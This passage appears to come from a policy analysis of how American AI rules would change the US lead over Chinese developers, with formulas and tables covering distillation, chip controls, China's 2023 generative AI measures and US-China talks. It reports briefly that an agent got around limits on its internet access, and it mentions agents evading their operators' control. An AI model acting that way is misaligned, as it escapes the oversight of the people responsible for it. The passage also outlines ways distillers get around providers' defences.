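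ByteDance provides better evidence than either side's statements. In July its founder, Zhang Yiming, told staff that the company would not distil other companies' models. He reportedly argued that distillation could keep closing the gap but would make it "difficult to truly surpass" the leaders, and he acknowledged that ByteDance was falling behind by not doing so. He had little reason to exaggerate his company's weakness. But one company's experience isn't enough to estimate how many months of progress depend on distillation, especially as its competitors may have kept doing it.

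### The autumn's defences

Anthropic and OpenAI have since made distillation harder. They hide their models' full reasoning, look for patterns of use that suggest copying, and have moved to close a loophole that still exposed the reasoning. Anthropic also charges for requests that Claude refuses, so failed attempts cost money. It says early evidence suggests these measures have cut the data harvested by 90 to 99 percent, at a possible cost of 5 to 7 percent of its revenue. OpenAI reports that its own testers now recover hidden reasoning in under 1 percent of attempts, down from 54 percent.

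No outsider has confirmed these figures, and a company can't count copying it doesn't detect. Even if they are right, 1 percent of the 180 million exchanges that Hindustan Times reports for five Chinese companies is still 1.8 million. DeepSeek's small model improved greatly with fewer than half that many examples. A frontier model needs far more, but the benefit of distillation will probably fall proportionally less than the number of exchanges.

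Anthropic expects attackers to get around the measures. Resellers in China offer access to Claude through foreign intermediaries, and some sell their users' conversations as training data, so a developer can buy an American model's outputs without opening an account. Researchers have shown that a model can learn to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary. Coding is particularly hard to protect, because customers must see the code, and a Chinese developer can check whether it works by running it.

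There are early signs that the restrictions are having an effect. In late November Tom's Hardware cited a report that DeepSeek was struggling with them, and said they could help widen the gap to nine months. But new limits on rented chips arrived at about the same time, so we couldn't tell from a wider gap which of the two had caused it.

### What Chinese developers do for themselves

Some specialists think Washington is wrong about what drives Chinese progress. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), an essay by an AI researcher, argues that distillation, or training on a stronger model's outputs, is not the main source of that progress, though it is an excellent way to start teaching a model to reason. Once a model can solve some problems, it can improve through its own attempts, and chips and engineering then matter more than a stronger model's outputs. War on the Rocks (2026) attributes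 the efficiency of DeepSeek's R1 mainly to a change in reinforcement learning, and describes Moonshot's work on groups of cooperating agents as homegrown. It concludes that ending distillation would slow Chinese progress but not stop it.

This seems to contradict the federal agencies, who say DeepSeek used copied material to train R1. Both accounts could be right, because a company can invent a better training method and still train on answers from someone else's model. They differ over which contributed more, and the public evidence doesn't settle it.

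China's strong researchers and DeepSeek's compute-saving designs are real advantages, although American developers can use the published designs too. ChinaTalk adds that American discoveries far outnumber Chinese ones.

Copying American models makes sense for Chinese developers at present, because it is quick and new American models come out often. AI Under Heaven reports that Chinese equivalents tend to appear four to six months after an American release. If American progress slowed, Chinese companies would have fewer new models to copy and more reason to follow ByteDance in building their own data and training systems. Some Chinese researchers think they will need such systems anyway if AI begins to build its own successors. An American slowdown might therefore delay Chinese developers by several months at first but make them more independent later.

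### A range for the knock-on delay

IFP estimated that distillation halves a 13-month lag. It didn't estimate what happens to Chinese progress when the supply of new American models slows, so we can't conclude that China would lose half of whatever America loses. c could be well above or below half.

Chinese models have stayed an average of seven months behind American ones since 2023, but this steady lag doesn't show how much they depend on American models either. The lag would have held steady if Chinese progress depended on American models, but also if both sides had been improving independently at the same speed. Distinguishing between these explanations would require a period in which American progress slowed down, and there hasn't been one.

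The past benefit helps set a ceiling on c. If drafting brings Chinese developers from 13 months behind to seven, losing all of it could delay them by about six months at most. They would then continue on their own, 13 months behind where American developers would have been without the rule. The Chinese delay c also shouldn't exceed the American delay d, since a model that arrives two months late delays a company that copies it by at most about two months. So c could be nearly as long as d when the American delay is short, but not much more than half of d when it is a year or more.

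Several things would keep it below the ceiling. Chinese developers haven't yet learned all they can from the models already on sale. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) found only one case of distillation that involved its strongest models, those of the Fable and Mythos class, and Z.ai reportedly gave up an attempt on Fable because its defences were harder to beat. A company that got past them could go on learning from Fable for months after American progress had slowed. If the autumn's defences work, they also reduce c, because the months Chinese developers lose now make L longer and leave less help for the rule to remove.

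But c is unlikely to be zero. Even with perfect defences against distillation, Chinese developers could still use published methods, see which ideas work, and buy older training tasks at a discount. A slowdown would delay all three.

A defensible range for c is between a quarter and three-quarters of the American delay, up to a maximum of about six months, with a half as the working figure:

c = s × d, where s is between 0.25 and 0.75, and c is at most 6

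The low end applies if the defences hold and Chinese companies quickly turn to their own research. The high end applies if copying continues much as it did in the summer of 2026. Nobody has measured s, so these limits are judgements. With these limits, a rule that delays American developers by two months would delay Chinese developers by two to six weeks. A sceptic can set s to zero, which gives Amodei's limit again unless other policies change the lead.

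For a release delay, d is close to zero, but Chinese developers still have to wait for the new model, so the same shares apply to the length of the wait. A rule that held every American model back for an extra two months would delay Chinese developers by the same two to six weeks. They would lose less time if they got access to the model during the wait, for example through one of the trusted partners who receive it early.

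## Account for China's own AI rules

Chinese developers are limited not only by American chips and models but also by their own government, which Sheehan points out regulates them more heavily than any other does. Most of the Chinese rules govern what a public chatbot may produce, which has little to do with how fast a company can train its next model, so they don't show that regulation is harmless. They also don't show that there is room for an equal amount of American regulation, because the measured American lead already includes any delay they cause.

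### What a developer must do before a launch

Beijing started with rules on recommendation algorithms in 2021 and then restricted deepfakes. The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), which matter most here, followed the arrival of ChatGPT. Seven central government agencies issued them in July of that year, and they took effect in August.

The measures require a company that offers a chatbot to the public in mainland China to use only training data and base models from lawful sources, and to get consent for personal information unless another law makes an exception. A strict reading of "lawful sources" could cause problems for a developer that trained on answers it got from Claude through false accounts, though the measures don't mention distillation. The company must also take steps to make its data more accurate and diverse. If people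 label the data by hand, it must give them clear rules and check samples of their work.

Any service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people also needs a security assessment, and its provider must file details of the algorithm with the authorities. This category is broad enough to cover any general-purpose chatbot.

Under the best-known requirement, Sheehan explains, developers ask the model thousands of questions on sensitive political and social topics, from "incitement to subvert state power" to age discrimination, and at least 90 percent of the answers must be "correct". Developers screen their training data in a similar way. The 90 percent pass mark isn't in the measures themselves. Chinese regulators often leave such details to technical standards, which companies and researchers help to write.

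The provider's duties continue after launch. If a chatbot produces illegal content, the provider must stop it, correct the model and report the incident. Inspectors can ask where the training data came from and how the algorithms work. In serious cases, the authorities can suspend the service.

At first, some companies waited several months to learn whether they could launch. The regulators barely understood the technology when they began meeting companies about their algorithms in 2022. They learned by writing test procedures and reviewing the results with the companies, and Sheehan now finds enforcement "far more streamlined and reasonable". He doesn't say how long companies wait today, so we can't use his account to estimate how much time an experienced regulator needs.

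### Where the measures stop

The exemptions in China's rules matter more for the American lead than the duties do. The 2023 measures don't apply to a company that researches, develops or uses generative AI without offering it to the mainland public. Before registering anything, a Chinese developer can therefore train as large a model as its chips allow, test it privately, and use it to help develop the next one. Development continues while the company waits for approval, so the wait delays only the release.

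The data rules are a partial exception, because a company that plans to launch a model in China has to think about them before training. Screening the training data takes staff time and probably removes some useful text. But the measures don't limit how large or long a training run can be, or what the finished model can do.

They also cover only services for people in mainland China, so they don't stop a company awaiting approval at home from selling its model in Brazil. A long delay would reduce the company's customers and revenue in China but wouldn't give American companies any extra time in other markets.

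It is less clear how the measures apply to open-weight models. They define a provider as anyone who uses the technology to offer generative services, "including … through programmable interfaces and other means". A programmable interface lets other companies' software send requests to a model that the provider runs. A developer that only publishes a model's parameters doesn't run the model for others, and the measures don't mention this case. The natural reading is that whoever builds a public chatbot on the published model in China has to register it, but regulators could stretch "other means" to cover publication itself. DeepSeek and Moonshot also offer their own chatbots, which need approval under either reading.

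The legal scholars Zou and Zhang describe the measures as an attempt to reduce the risks of public-facing services, above all unsafe content. The list of banned content starts with inciting the overthrow of the socialist system and also includes separatism, terrorism, ethnic hatred, obscenity and "fake and harmful information". Some clauses protect consumers, for example by requiring providers to keep children from becoming addicted to their services. The measures address catastrophic risk only incidentally. A request for help with a bomb might fall under the ban on terrorism, but nothing requires a developer to find out whether its model can break into a power company or evade its operators' control, so a model that can do both could pass if it answered the political questions acceptably.

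### Labels, companions and jobs

Later Chinese rules have moved towards consumer protection. The 2023 measures already directed providers to label generated images and video, and Sheehan reports that China has since made labels mandatory for AI-generated content. The labelling rule addresses deception and applies to what a model produces, so a company can train a model and use it internally without labelling anything for the public.

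China's rules on human-like AI services, such as companion chatbots, took effect on 15 July 2026. They fit a concern about psychological harm to users that Sheehan described in June. The South China Morning Post reported that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable customised human-like agents as the date approached, so the rules changed products. But they govern what a company offers to users, and a company that withdraws a companion chatbot can keep training the model behind it. If someone else builds a companion chatbot on an open-weight model, that service is the obvious target for a regulator.

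Sheehan also mentions Chinese measures on job losses from AI, which are even further from the subject of the American bills. Of the possible changes, only the limit on foreign access that Beijing was reportedly considering in July might directly affect the most capable models. It could stop Chinese companies from publishing their best models' parameters for the rest of the world to download, but Chinese developers could still train and use those models at home.

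### China regulated, then caught up

When the 2023 measures took effect, the best Chinese models were far behind the American ones and seemed likely to fall further behind. Instead, Chinese companies began releasing models that competed with American ones on ability and beat them on efficiency. Sheehan concludes that regulation and competition are compatible. He doesn't claim that the rules caused the progress, and he advises Washington not to copy them.

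He attributes the progress mainly to talent and resources, which he thinks matter more than policy, and partly to how China makes rules. Chinese officials call their method "small, fast, flexible". They issue a narrow regulation on one problem, see how it works, and reuse its tools in the next. The European Union instead chose a single comprehensive law.

"Largely caught up" is generous to Chinese developers, who still trail by about seven months. Even so, Sheehan's example disproves the broad claim that no country can impose demanding tests on AI companies and remain competitive. China did so for three years and has the second-best models in the world. Its experience is also good evidence that the American rules most like its own, California's reporting duties and the voluntary testing in the June executive order, are compatible with staying competitive, because both are much less demanding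 than Beijing's.

The example can't show how Chinese developers would have done without the rules. Perhaps they would be only five months behind today. Some companies gave up generative AI because of the requirements, and one of them might have become another DeepSeek. If capital, talent and chips matter as much as Sheehan thinks, anyone who looks only at the final result could miss a delay of a month or two caused by the rules.

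His example also comes from rules on public services. A legislator considering a pause in training or a cap on research compute can learn almost nothing from it, because the Chinese measures exempt the activity that such a rule would stop.

China's rules probably also did less harm to its AI companies because those companies were following American ones. A company that waited several months for approval in 2023 could use the time to study newer American models and copy what worked. The same delay could set an American company at the frontier back further, because it has nobody to copy. Chinese companies were also safer from foreign competition while they waited, because the measures let the authorities block foreign services that don't comply.

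Beijing also combined its demands with help. The measures promise "tolerant and cautious" supervision, encourage companies to share computing resources, and call for public collections of training data. An American agency that has to apply a statute and defend its decisions in court may find it harder to relax a test that turns out to be too slow. Congress could copy the more useful part of China's approach by paying for regulators who understand the technology. Sheehan suggests building on CAISI, whose staff already test models with OpenAI and Anthropic.

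### What the measured gap already contains

In the formula for the lead, L compares American models with Chinese models that companies built under China's existing rules. L therefore already includes any delay those rules cause, so the formula has no separate term for them.

Suppose the 2023 measures set Chinese developers back a month, so that their best model is seven months behind instead of six. The seven-month gap that analysts measure already includes that delay. A legislator who adds another month "because China regulates too" counts the delay twice and gets eight.

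Chinese companies face heavier duties than American ones in several respects. A new American rule would still reduce today's lead by as much as if those duties didn't exist, because they would be in place both before and after it. It is the same mistake to argue that fairness gives American regulators room to add matching duties without reducing the lead.

China's rules affect this calculation only if they change. If Beijing abolished its tests, and they had been delaying development by a month, Chinese developers would gradually recover that month and the lead would shrink. They would probably recover less, since the measures don't regulate development. A new Chinese rule that slowed training would lengthen the lead. The July rules on human-like services are so recent that the autumn estimates may not show their full effect, but a rule on companion chatbots is unlikely to affect estimates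 based on mathematics, coding and hacking.

A Chinese policy adopted in response to an American rule is counted in e, which would rise if Beijing slowed its own developers and fall if it sped them up.

### What the two governments have agreed

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start a dialogue on AI between their governments. TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted a "protocol" to keep the most powerful models away from non-state actors. Bessent leads the talks for the United States and Vice Premier He Lifeng for China. They held the first session during trade negotiations between 20 and 23 September, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*.

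The two sides announced the results a few days later, at the end of Xi's visit to Washington. *Urgent* (2026), a bulletin from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, lists a continuing dialogue on risks and benefits, another round in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. American officials call the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for the technology. Bessent said later rounds could deal with autonomous agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

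The incident channel still needs rules. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government must first require its own companies to report serious incidents, and that the two must then agree on which to share. Neither country has quite what he describes. California, New York and Illinois require companies to report incidents, but to state officials. China's 2023 measures require providers to report illegal content and illegal uses, which isn't the same as reporting an escaped AI agent.

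Yuyuan Tantian is a social media outlet of the state broadcaster CCTV, according to World Journal's *中美11月將針對AI對話 央視旗下媒體提出3方向*. Its *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* cites people close to the Chinese negotiators and proposes that the American and Chinese governments agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control, then decide which incidents to report, how quickly, and what happens to a side that fails to do so. It also proposes that more countries take part.

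In a speech on 10 November, Bessent also said he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release (Reuters, in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen nine days later. Afterwards Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). No written statement from the meeting mentions that agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

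UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese report, gave 27 November as the date of the next session of the US-China AI dialogue. Nothing either government had announced before then would slow a Chinese developer. An incident channel carries messages after something has gone wrong, and a shared testing method delays a model only if someone is required to use it.

### Would Beijing match an American slowdown?

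China's official statements favour talks on AI safety but reject a slower pace of development. When American AI executives called for a slowdown in September, China's foreign ministry rebutted them and warned against "spreading panic", according to Guancha's *美财长：美方愿与中方讨论人工智能“共同风险”* (2026). Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that in Shenzhen Xi asked for closer coordination against AI safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control. A government can want both without wanting its companies to delay training their models.

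But Beijing was responding to executives, and the American government had rejected the same proposal. Trump's position is unclear. During the Shenzhen visit he said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, yet Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* cites a Fox News report in which he said he and Xi both wanted regulations. No one has seen how Beijing would react to a binding American law that slows American companies.

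Specialists disagree about how far cooperation could go. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most the relationship allows. He says the United States is ahead, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. An American slowdown would presumably strengthen that belief. Yuyuan Tantian is more hopeful, though as a state outlet it has a reason to present Beijing as willing. It reports that the people it spoke to on both sides think cooperation is more likely than it was some months ago. One of them, the California state senator Jerry McNerney, suggested that California could build trust with China first if Washington was slow.

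Abiri, who teaches law in China, has argued that competition keeps both governments from regulating AI as strictly as they otherwise might and reduces international agreements to declarations. If he is right, a serious American rule would remove one of Beijing's reasons for avoiding stricter rules. His November article in Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), proposes that the next US-China talks cover what developers must do before they release a system.

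Beijing could match that kind of American rule most easily. Its regulators already register models and test them before launch, and are used to adding requirements to existing procedures. They could add questions about hacking or biological weapons to the current test, perhaps within months. They have no comparable procedure for slowing a training run, and would first have to remove the research exemption from the 2023 measures. If Beijing copied a 30-day American wait before release, neither country's development would slow much and the public lead would stay about the same.

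Chip limits make any larger bargain harder. Amodei wants a slowdown and tighter chip controls together, but Beijing regards the controls as hostile. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University thought in May that discussing chips in separate meetings would improve the atmosphere, and in September the negotiators did leave export controls out, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). Two Chinese ministries objected to the limits on chip rental that the Commerce Department issued on 16 November, but Xi still met Trump three days later and asked for more coordination on AI safety. So the controls haven't ended the talks, though the talks haven't yet required Beijing to give up much.

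China might instead try to speed up, but an American slowdown wouldn't relieve its shortage of chips and memory, as Qian points out. Beijing could ease that shortage considerably by letting its companies buy Nvidia's H200 in quantity, which it hasn't done. Bessent still saw few orders in November. The prospect of overtaking the United States during a pause might persuade Beijing to allow the purchases, but Washington could refuse to license the sales.

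Beijing will most likely carry on much as before, so zero is the prudent value for its response in the sum. A promise to coordinate or a new rule on chatbots wouldn't justify a higher value. Before using one, a legislator would need to see a Chinese rule in force that restricts training or internal use, and some way for outsiders to check that companies obey it. A negative value would be reasonable if Beijing began approving large H200 purchases after the American rule passed and Washington kept licensing them.

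## Calculate what an American rule does to the lead

If the American lead is seven months, none of the five rules below would put Chinese developers ahead within two years, even if slowing American developers did not slow Chinese ones. Two come close. One cuts American compute to a quarter, and the other slows American progress by a quarter for the full two years. If the lead is four months, either could put Chinese developers ahead.

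These sums are illustrations, not forecasts. Each applies L′ = L − d + c + e to the low, central and high leads of four, seven and nine months. The knock-on delay, c, takes two values: zero, as Amodei's limit implies, and half of the American delay, the working figure for drafting. The effect of other policies, e, is zero because a rule includes no chip controls unless its drafters add them. The decimals make the steps easier to follow, but no input is accurate to a tenth of a month.

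### Reporting and audits

Suppose again that compliance takes 2 percent of every American developer's research effort. After one year:

d = 0.02 × 12 = 0.24

c = 0.5 × 0.24 = 0.12

L′ = 7 − 0.24 + 0.12 + 0 = 6.88

The lead shrinks by about four days, or by a week if c is zero. If it shrank by a week every year, a seven-month lead would take 29 years to disappear.

Astral Codex Ten arrives at a similar burden by adding up costs. It puts the yearly budgets of METR and Apollo Research, two non-profits that test models for dangerous abilities, at about $20 million together. It allows $25 million for a company to do the same work and compares that with $25 billion or more to train GPT-6. That makes testing about a thousandth of the cost. People at AI companies told the author that staff, complexity and delay would bring the real figure nearer 1 percent, and he adds another 1 percent for later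 demands such as outside audits. A tenfold compute advantage would then become a 9.8-fold one. At 3.25 months per doubling of compute, the setback is

d = 3.25 × log₂(10 ÷ 9.8) ≈ 0.09 months

or about three days.

This loss doesn't grow, because a company that always has 2 percent less compute stays three days behind where it would have been. A company whose research always runs 2 percent slower loses another week every year. Compliance probably has some of both effects. The author's cost figures are guesses from late 2025, but the real costs could be several times higher without threatening the lead. He worries more about laws like Colorado's 2024 law, which put duties on the schools, hospitals and small businesses that use AI. Those duties could slow adoption a good deal, and L doesn't measure adoption.

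### A 30-day test before release

If the test delays only the release, the engineers keep working and d is zero. Chinese developers wait a month longer for a new model to learn from, and on the working figure they lose half of that month:

L′ = 7 − 0 + 0.5 + 0 = 7.5

In theory, the rule lengthens the lead in development by two weeks. It shortens the lead between models on sale by two weeks, because the American model goes on sale a month late and the Chinese model half a month late. Both changes are too small to measure.

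Now suppose that all American research stops for those 30 days:

L′ = 7 − 1 + 0.5 + 0 = 6.5

With c at zero, the answer is 6. Losing one month would not endanger even a four-month lead, but repeated losses would. A developer that launched three frontier models a year and stopped all research for a month each time would lose three months a year. At that rate, with c at zero, a seven-month lead would last 28 months.

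No developer works like that. A test might occupy some engineers and chips. If it took a tenth of the company's research capacity for 30 days, d would be 0.1 months per model. The first calculation is much closer to the truth, as long as the company's own staff are allowed to use the model during testing.

### A six-month hold on release

A longer hold makes the internal and public leads move apart. Take seven months for the public lead today and nine for the internal one. Development continues, so d is zero, and Chinese developers lose half of the six-month wait:

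internal lead = 9 − 0 + 3 = 12

public lead = 7 − 6 + 3 = 4

If the rule didn't slow Chinese developers at all, the internal lead would stay at nine months and the public lead would fall to one. If the public lead started at four months, the result would be somewhere between a one-month lead and a two-month deficit. With a deficit, the best model anyone could buy would be Chinese, even though American companies had much better ones internally.

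Those offices have to be secure, because a thief who copied a model during the six months would destroy the internal lead that the hold was supposed to protect. The companies would also have less to sell, and if they cut research as a result, d would no longer be zero. If the lost income slowed research by a tenth for a year, the internal lead would shrink by 1.2 months, leaving 10.8 months even if Chinese developers lost nothing more.

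### American compute halved, then quartered

At 3.25 months per halving, a cap that halved the compute of every American developer gives

L′ = 7 − 3.25 + 1.63 + 0 = 5.38

and a cap that quartered it gives

L′ = 7 − 6.5 + 3.25 + 0 = 3.75

If c is zero, the two answers are 3.75 and 0.5. Quartering would exactly erase a lead of 6.5 months, which is the lag 80,000 Hours reports.

That last result is hard to believe. After the cut, American developers would still have about four times as much compute as their Chinese rivals, which gives them a lead of 6.5 months. To draw level, Chinese developers would have to recover all of that lead by copying companies that were no longer ahead of them. Copying must get less useful as the gap closes, because there is less left to copy. ByteDance's founder made much the same point when he banned distillation, according to AI Under Heaven. So c can't stay at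 zero all the way to parity. If copying always recovered half of whatever lead compute gave, the Americans would keep 3.25 months, which is also what the formula gives when c is half of d. Nobody has tested whether copying recovers a constant share of the lead.

A cut in compute to one sixteenth is a useful check on this calculation. It makes d 13 months and brings c to its ceiling of six, so a seven-month lead falls to zero. The lead should be zero in this case, because both sides would have equal compute.

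The rate could be wrong. Other estimates of the value of compute imply a delay of two to seven months per halving. At seven months per halving, quartering American compute would set American developers back 14 months, which would erase a seven-month lead even if Chinese developers were set back seven months.

The effect also depends on how the cap is worded. The calculation assumes that American developers keep a fixed share of the compute they would otherwise have had. If a law instead froze their compute at today's amount, they would lose another 3.25 months each time it would otherwise have doubled. Sellers would also look for other buyers for the chips that American companies may not use, so a cap without tight export controls could make e negative.

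### Progress slowed by a quarter for two years

A law might slow research continuously, for example by restricting how much of it AI may do. If American developers make nine months of progress in every twelve, then after two years

d = 0.25 × 24 = 6

With c at zero:

L′ = 7 − 6 + 0 + 0 = 1

With c at half of d:

L′ = 7 − 6 + 3 + 0 = 4

The lead doesn't recover when the law ends. It stays at one or four months until something else changes it.

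If the law continued and c stayed at zero, American developers would lose a quarter of a month every month. Chinese developers would catch up after 7 ÷ 0.25 = 28 months, or after 16 months if the lead were four months and 36 if it were nine. If Chinese developers lost half as much time as the Americans, up to the ceiling of six months, d would have to reach 7 + 6 = 13 months before they caught up, which would take 52 months.

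The table below gives the results for all three leads, in months. The first number in each cell is the result if c is zero. The second is the result if Chinese developers lose time equal to half the American delay or, for a release delay, half the wait.

| Rule | d | L = 4 | L = 7 | L = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting and audits, after one year | 0.24 | 3.8 / 3.9 | 6.8 / 6.9 | 8.8 / 8.9 |
| 30-day test, release delay only | 0 | 4 / 4.5 | 7 / 7.5 | 9 / 9.5 |
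| 30-day test, a month of research lost | 1 | 3 / 3.5 | 6 / 6.5 | 8 / 8.5 |
| Six-month hold, internal lead | 0 | 4 / 7 | 7 / 10 | 9 / 12 |
| Six-month hold, public lead | 0 | −2 / 1 | 1 / 4 | 3 / 6 |
| Compute halved | 3.25 | 0.8 / 2.4 | 3.8 / 5.4 | 5.8 / 7.4 |
| Compute quartered | 6.5 | −2.5 / 0.8 | 0.5 / 3.8 | 2.5 / 5.8 |
| A quarter slower for two years | 6 | −2 / 1 | 1 / 4 | 3 / 6 |

Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead is far enough, and the same arithmetic can give an answer. Someone who would accept the two-year slowdown but wants a three-month lead at the end of it needs a lead of 6 − 3 + 3 = 6 months today, with c at three months. If they think c is zero, they need nine months.

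### A similar analysis from December

A ChinaTalk article of 3 December examines two ways of slowing AI development. In one, the government restricts what companies may use, such as compute or automated research. In the other, companies keep building but hold new models back longer for testing. The author concludes that the restrictions would erase a chunk of the American lead but probably not all of it, and that release delays would probably preserve the true gap with China and might widen it. He takes this as support for the United States regulating without waiting for an agreement with China.

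The calculations above mostly agree with ChinaTalk's. Halving compute shortens every lead in the table but ends none of them, and a six-month hold leaves the internal lead the same or longer. For quartered compute, the calculations above give worse results than ChinaTalk's, mainly because they start from a shorter lead. ChinaTalk starts from nine months, including two for unreleased models, and expects Chinese developers to slow down when American progress slows. On those assumptions, quartering compute leaves a lead of 5.8 months. With a starting lead of four months and no knock-on delay for Chinese developers, the same rule gives −2.5 months, meaning that Chinese developers move ahead.

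The article's example of a six-month hold on releases assumes that the knock-on delay to Chinese companies, c, is also six months, so a public lead of seven months stays at seven. If c is instead half the wait, the lead falls to four months. The lower figure seems safer, since Chinese companies would continue their own research during the wait and could still learn from models already on sale.

The article says the two policies can go together. Suppose a law halved compute and also added a six-month hold. New American models would reach the public 3.25 + 6 = 9.25 months late, and half of that is about 4.6:

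internal lead = 9 − 3.25 + 4.6 ≈ 10.4

public lead = 7 − 9.25 + 4.6 ≈ 2.4

The internal lead is longer than before, even though American developers have lost half their compute. This result depends entirely on c. If c is zero, the internal lead falls to 5.75 months and the best Chinese model on the market is more than two months ahead.

### The pauses of 2026

American developers slowed down a little in 2026. OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) described a pause of several weeks in its riskier training environments. In late September, OpenAI announced a wider pause for its most capable models after an agent got around limits on its internet access. Anthropic then delayed the start of pretraining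 for its next model from November to January.

Before the pauses, estimates of the gap were fairly small. NDTV reported that the UK's AI Security Institute found leading Chinese open-weight models four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. scaling01 estimated that Kimi K3 was about five months behind overall. McGuire told the Council on Foreign Relations that the joint British and American assessment suggested a gap of about six months in hacking.

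The gap did not shrink afterwards. Associated Press' *As the World Debates the Risks of AI* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 fell from third place on the Artificial Analysis index in July to ninth by mid-September, as Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI released new models. In November, Barry put the best open-weight model six to seven months behind in hacking, and late that month Tom's Hardware reported that the gap could reach nine months. The December estimate for Chinese models overall was six and a half months.

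A pause can shorten the lead even when the effect is too small to measure. If every American developer had stopped all work for two weeks, d would have been half a month and c perhaps a quarter of a month, so the lead would have shortened by about a week. The error margin on a single Chinese model's score in Epoch's index is equivalent to two and a half months, roughly ten times as much, so no measurement could have detected the change.

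The real pauses were also smaller than that. They covered parts of the work at one or two companies while others carried on, and the lead depends on whichever American developer is in front. The models that pushed Kimi K3 down the rankings came from earlier training, so any lost progress would appear in later models. The effect of Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining may not show until well into 2027. Meanwhile, Chinese developers were losing access to rented chips and to Claude's reasoning, which could widen the gap whatever American companies did. The record is evidence against the idea that Chinese developers will take the lead as soon as American ones pause, but it supports few other conclusions.

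### Common errors

Four mistakes account for many of the wilder claims in both directions. Here is what each does to the answer, in months.

| Error | Example | With the error | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting a release delay as lost development | Six-month hold, internal lead of 9 | 3 to 6 | 9 to 12 |
| Assuming Chinese developers lose nothing | A quarter slower for two years, lead of 7 | 1 | 2.5 to 5.5 |
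| Assuming they lose as much as Americans do | The same | 7 | 2.5 to 5.5 |
| Treating tighter chip controls as certain | The same, with c at 3 | 6.8 | 4 to 6.8 |

Zuckerberg's warning about slower releases is an example of the first mistake. Amodei's limit contains the second, since it treats Chinese projects as "unpaced" whatever American companies do. The water-skier comparison in Hindustan Times tends towards the third, since it implies that the boat can slow down by any amount. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* disputes this belief, that Chinese progress would stop or slow sharply without American models. Interconnects adds that the known cases had very mixed effects and that nobody can tell how much use went untracked, which is why c has a range.

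The fourth mistake has become more tempting since November, because the new limits on rented chips seem to be working. According to Mint's *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*, the Institute for Progress estimates that remote access supplies nearly a quarter of China's AI compute and smuggling another fifth. Losing the first would add about 1.3 months to the American lead at 3.25 months per doubling. Losing both would leave Chinese developers with 55 percent of their compute and add

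3.25 × log₂(1 ÷ 0.55) ≈ 2.8 months

which is where the 6.8 in the table comes from.

Some Chinese companies already report trouble. Tencent's president told analysts that training of its Hunyuan models would slow. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) says Z.ai's GLM-5.5, due in November, may slip to the first quarter of 2027 or later. A person familiar with Moonshot said its major releases, now about six months apart, could come more than a year apart if it lost all its overseas compute.

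China may not lose all of this compute. The Commerce Department's rule took effect on 19 November, but some data centres that already serve Chinese customers have until 17 February to get permission, and officials will decide case by case. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are thought to hold large stocks of Nvidia chips. Mint also reports that middlemen might lease compute in Japan or Kazakhstan, and that many H200s are said to be in Hong Kong, and Beijing could let them into the mainland. Analysts told AFP that, over a longer period, the pressure could speed up the move to Chinese chips (*US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*, The Straits Times).

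Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that defences against distillation take effect first, because they affect the updates Chinese companies release between major models. He said a shortage of rented compute mainly affects the large pretraining runs behind flagship models. A legislator who measures the gap early in 2027 may therefore see little of the chip rule's eventual effect. That effect belongs in L, not in e, because the Commerce Department adopted the rule without any frontier law.

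### If AI speeds up research

All these calculations count months at today's pace of progress. The objection that deserves the most attention is that the pace is about to rise. Once AI does most of the research, the US could lose as much progress in a month of delay as it does in several months now, and a table based on the past wouldn't show this.

Suppose that some level of ability lets a developer do research twice as fast, and that American developers reach it today and Chinese developers in seven months. During those seven months the Americans make 14 months of progress at the old pace, so their lead doubles to 14. Now add a rule that delays them by two months, with c at zero. They have only five months alone with the faster methods and end up ten months ahead. The two-month delay has cost four months of lead. More generally,

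final lead = g × L′

where g is the number of times faster that research becomes. Acceleration makes a delay more expensive, but it doesn't change who is in front. If L′ is positive, the American lead grows, and if L′ is negative, the Chinese lead does. A reporting rule that leaves 6.9 months instead of seven would, after a doubling, leave 13.8 instead of 14. For a rule that leaves L′ near zero, as quartering compute might, an error of a month in L could decide which country gets the larger lead.

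A rule that forbids the faster methods themselves is more dangerous, and Khanna's planned bill could have that effect. Suppose American developers reach the new level but are forbidden to use it, while Chinese developers reach it seven months later and do use it. The Chinese then gain a month every month and catch up 14 months after the start, half the time it would take under the law that slowed American progress by a quarter.

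They would need chips to do it, because automated researchers run on compute. If China's chip shortage limited its developers to a 50% speedup instead of a doubling, parity would take 21 months. But they might reach the new level in less than seven months, because AI research is mostly software work, as ChinaTalk notes, and Chinese models are closest to American ones at writing software with agents.

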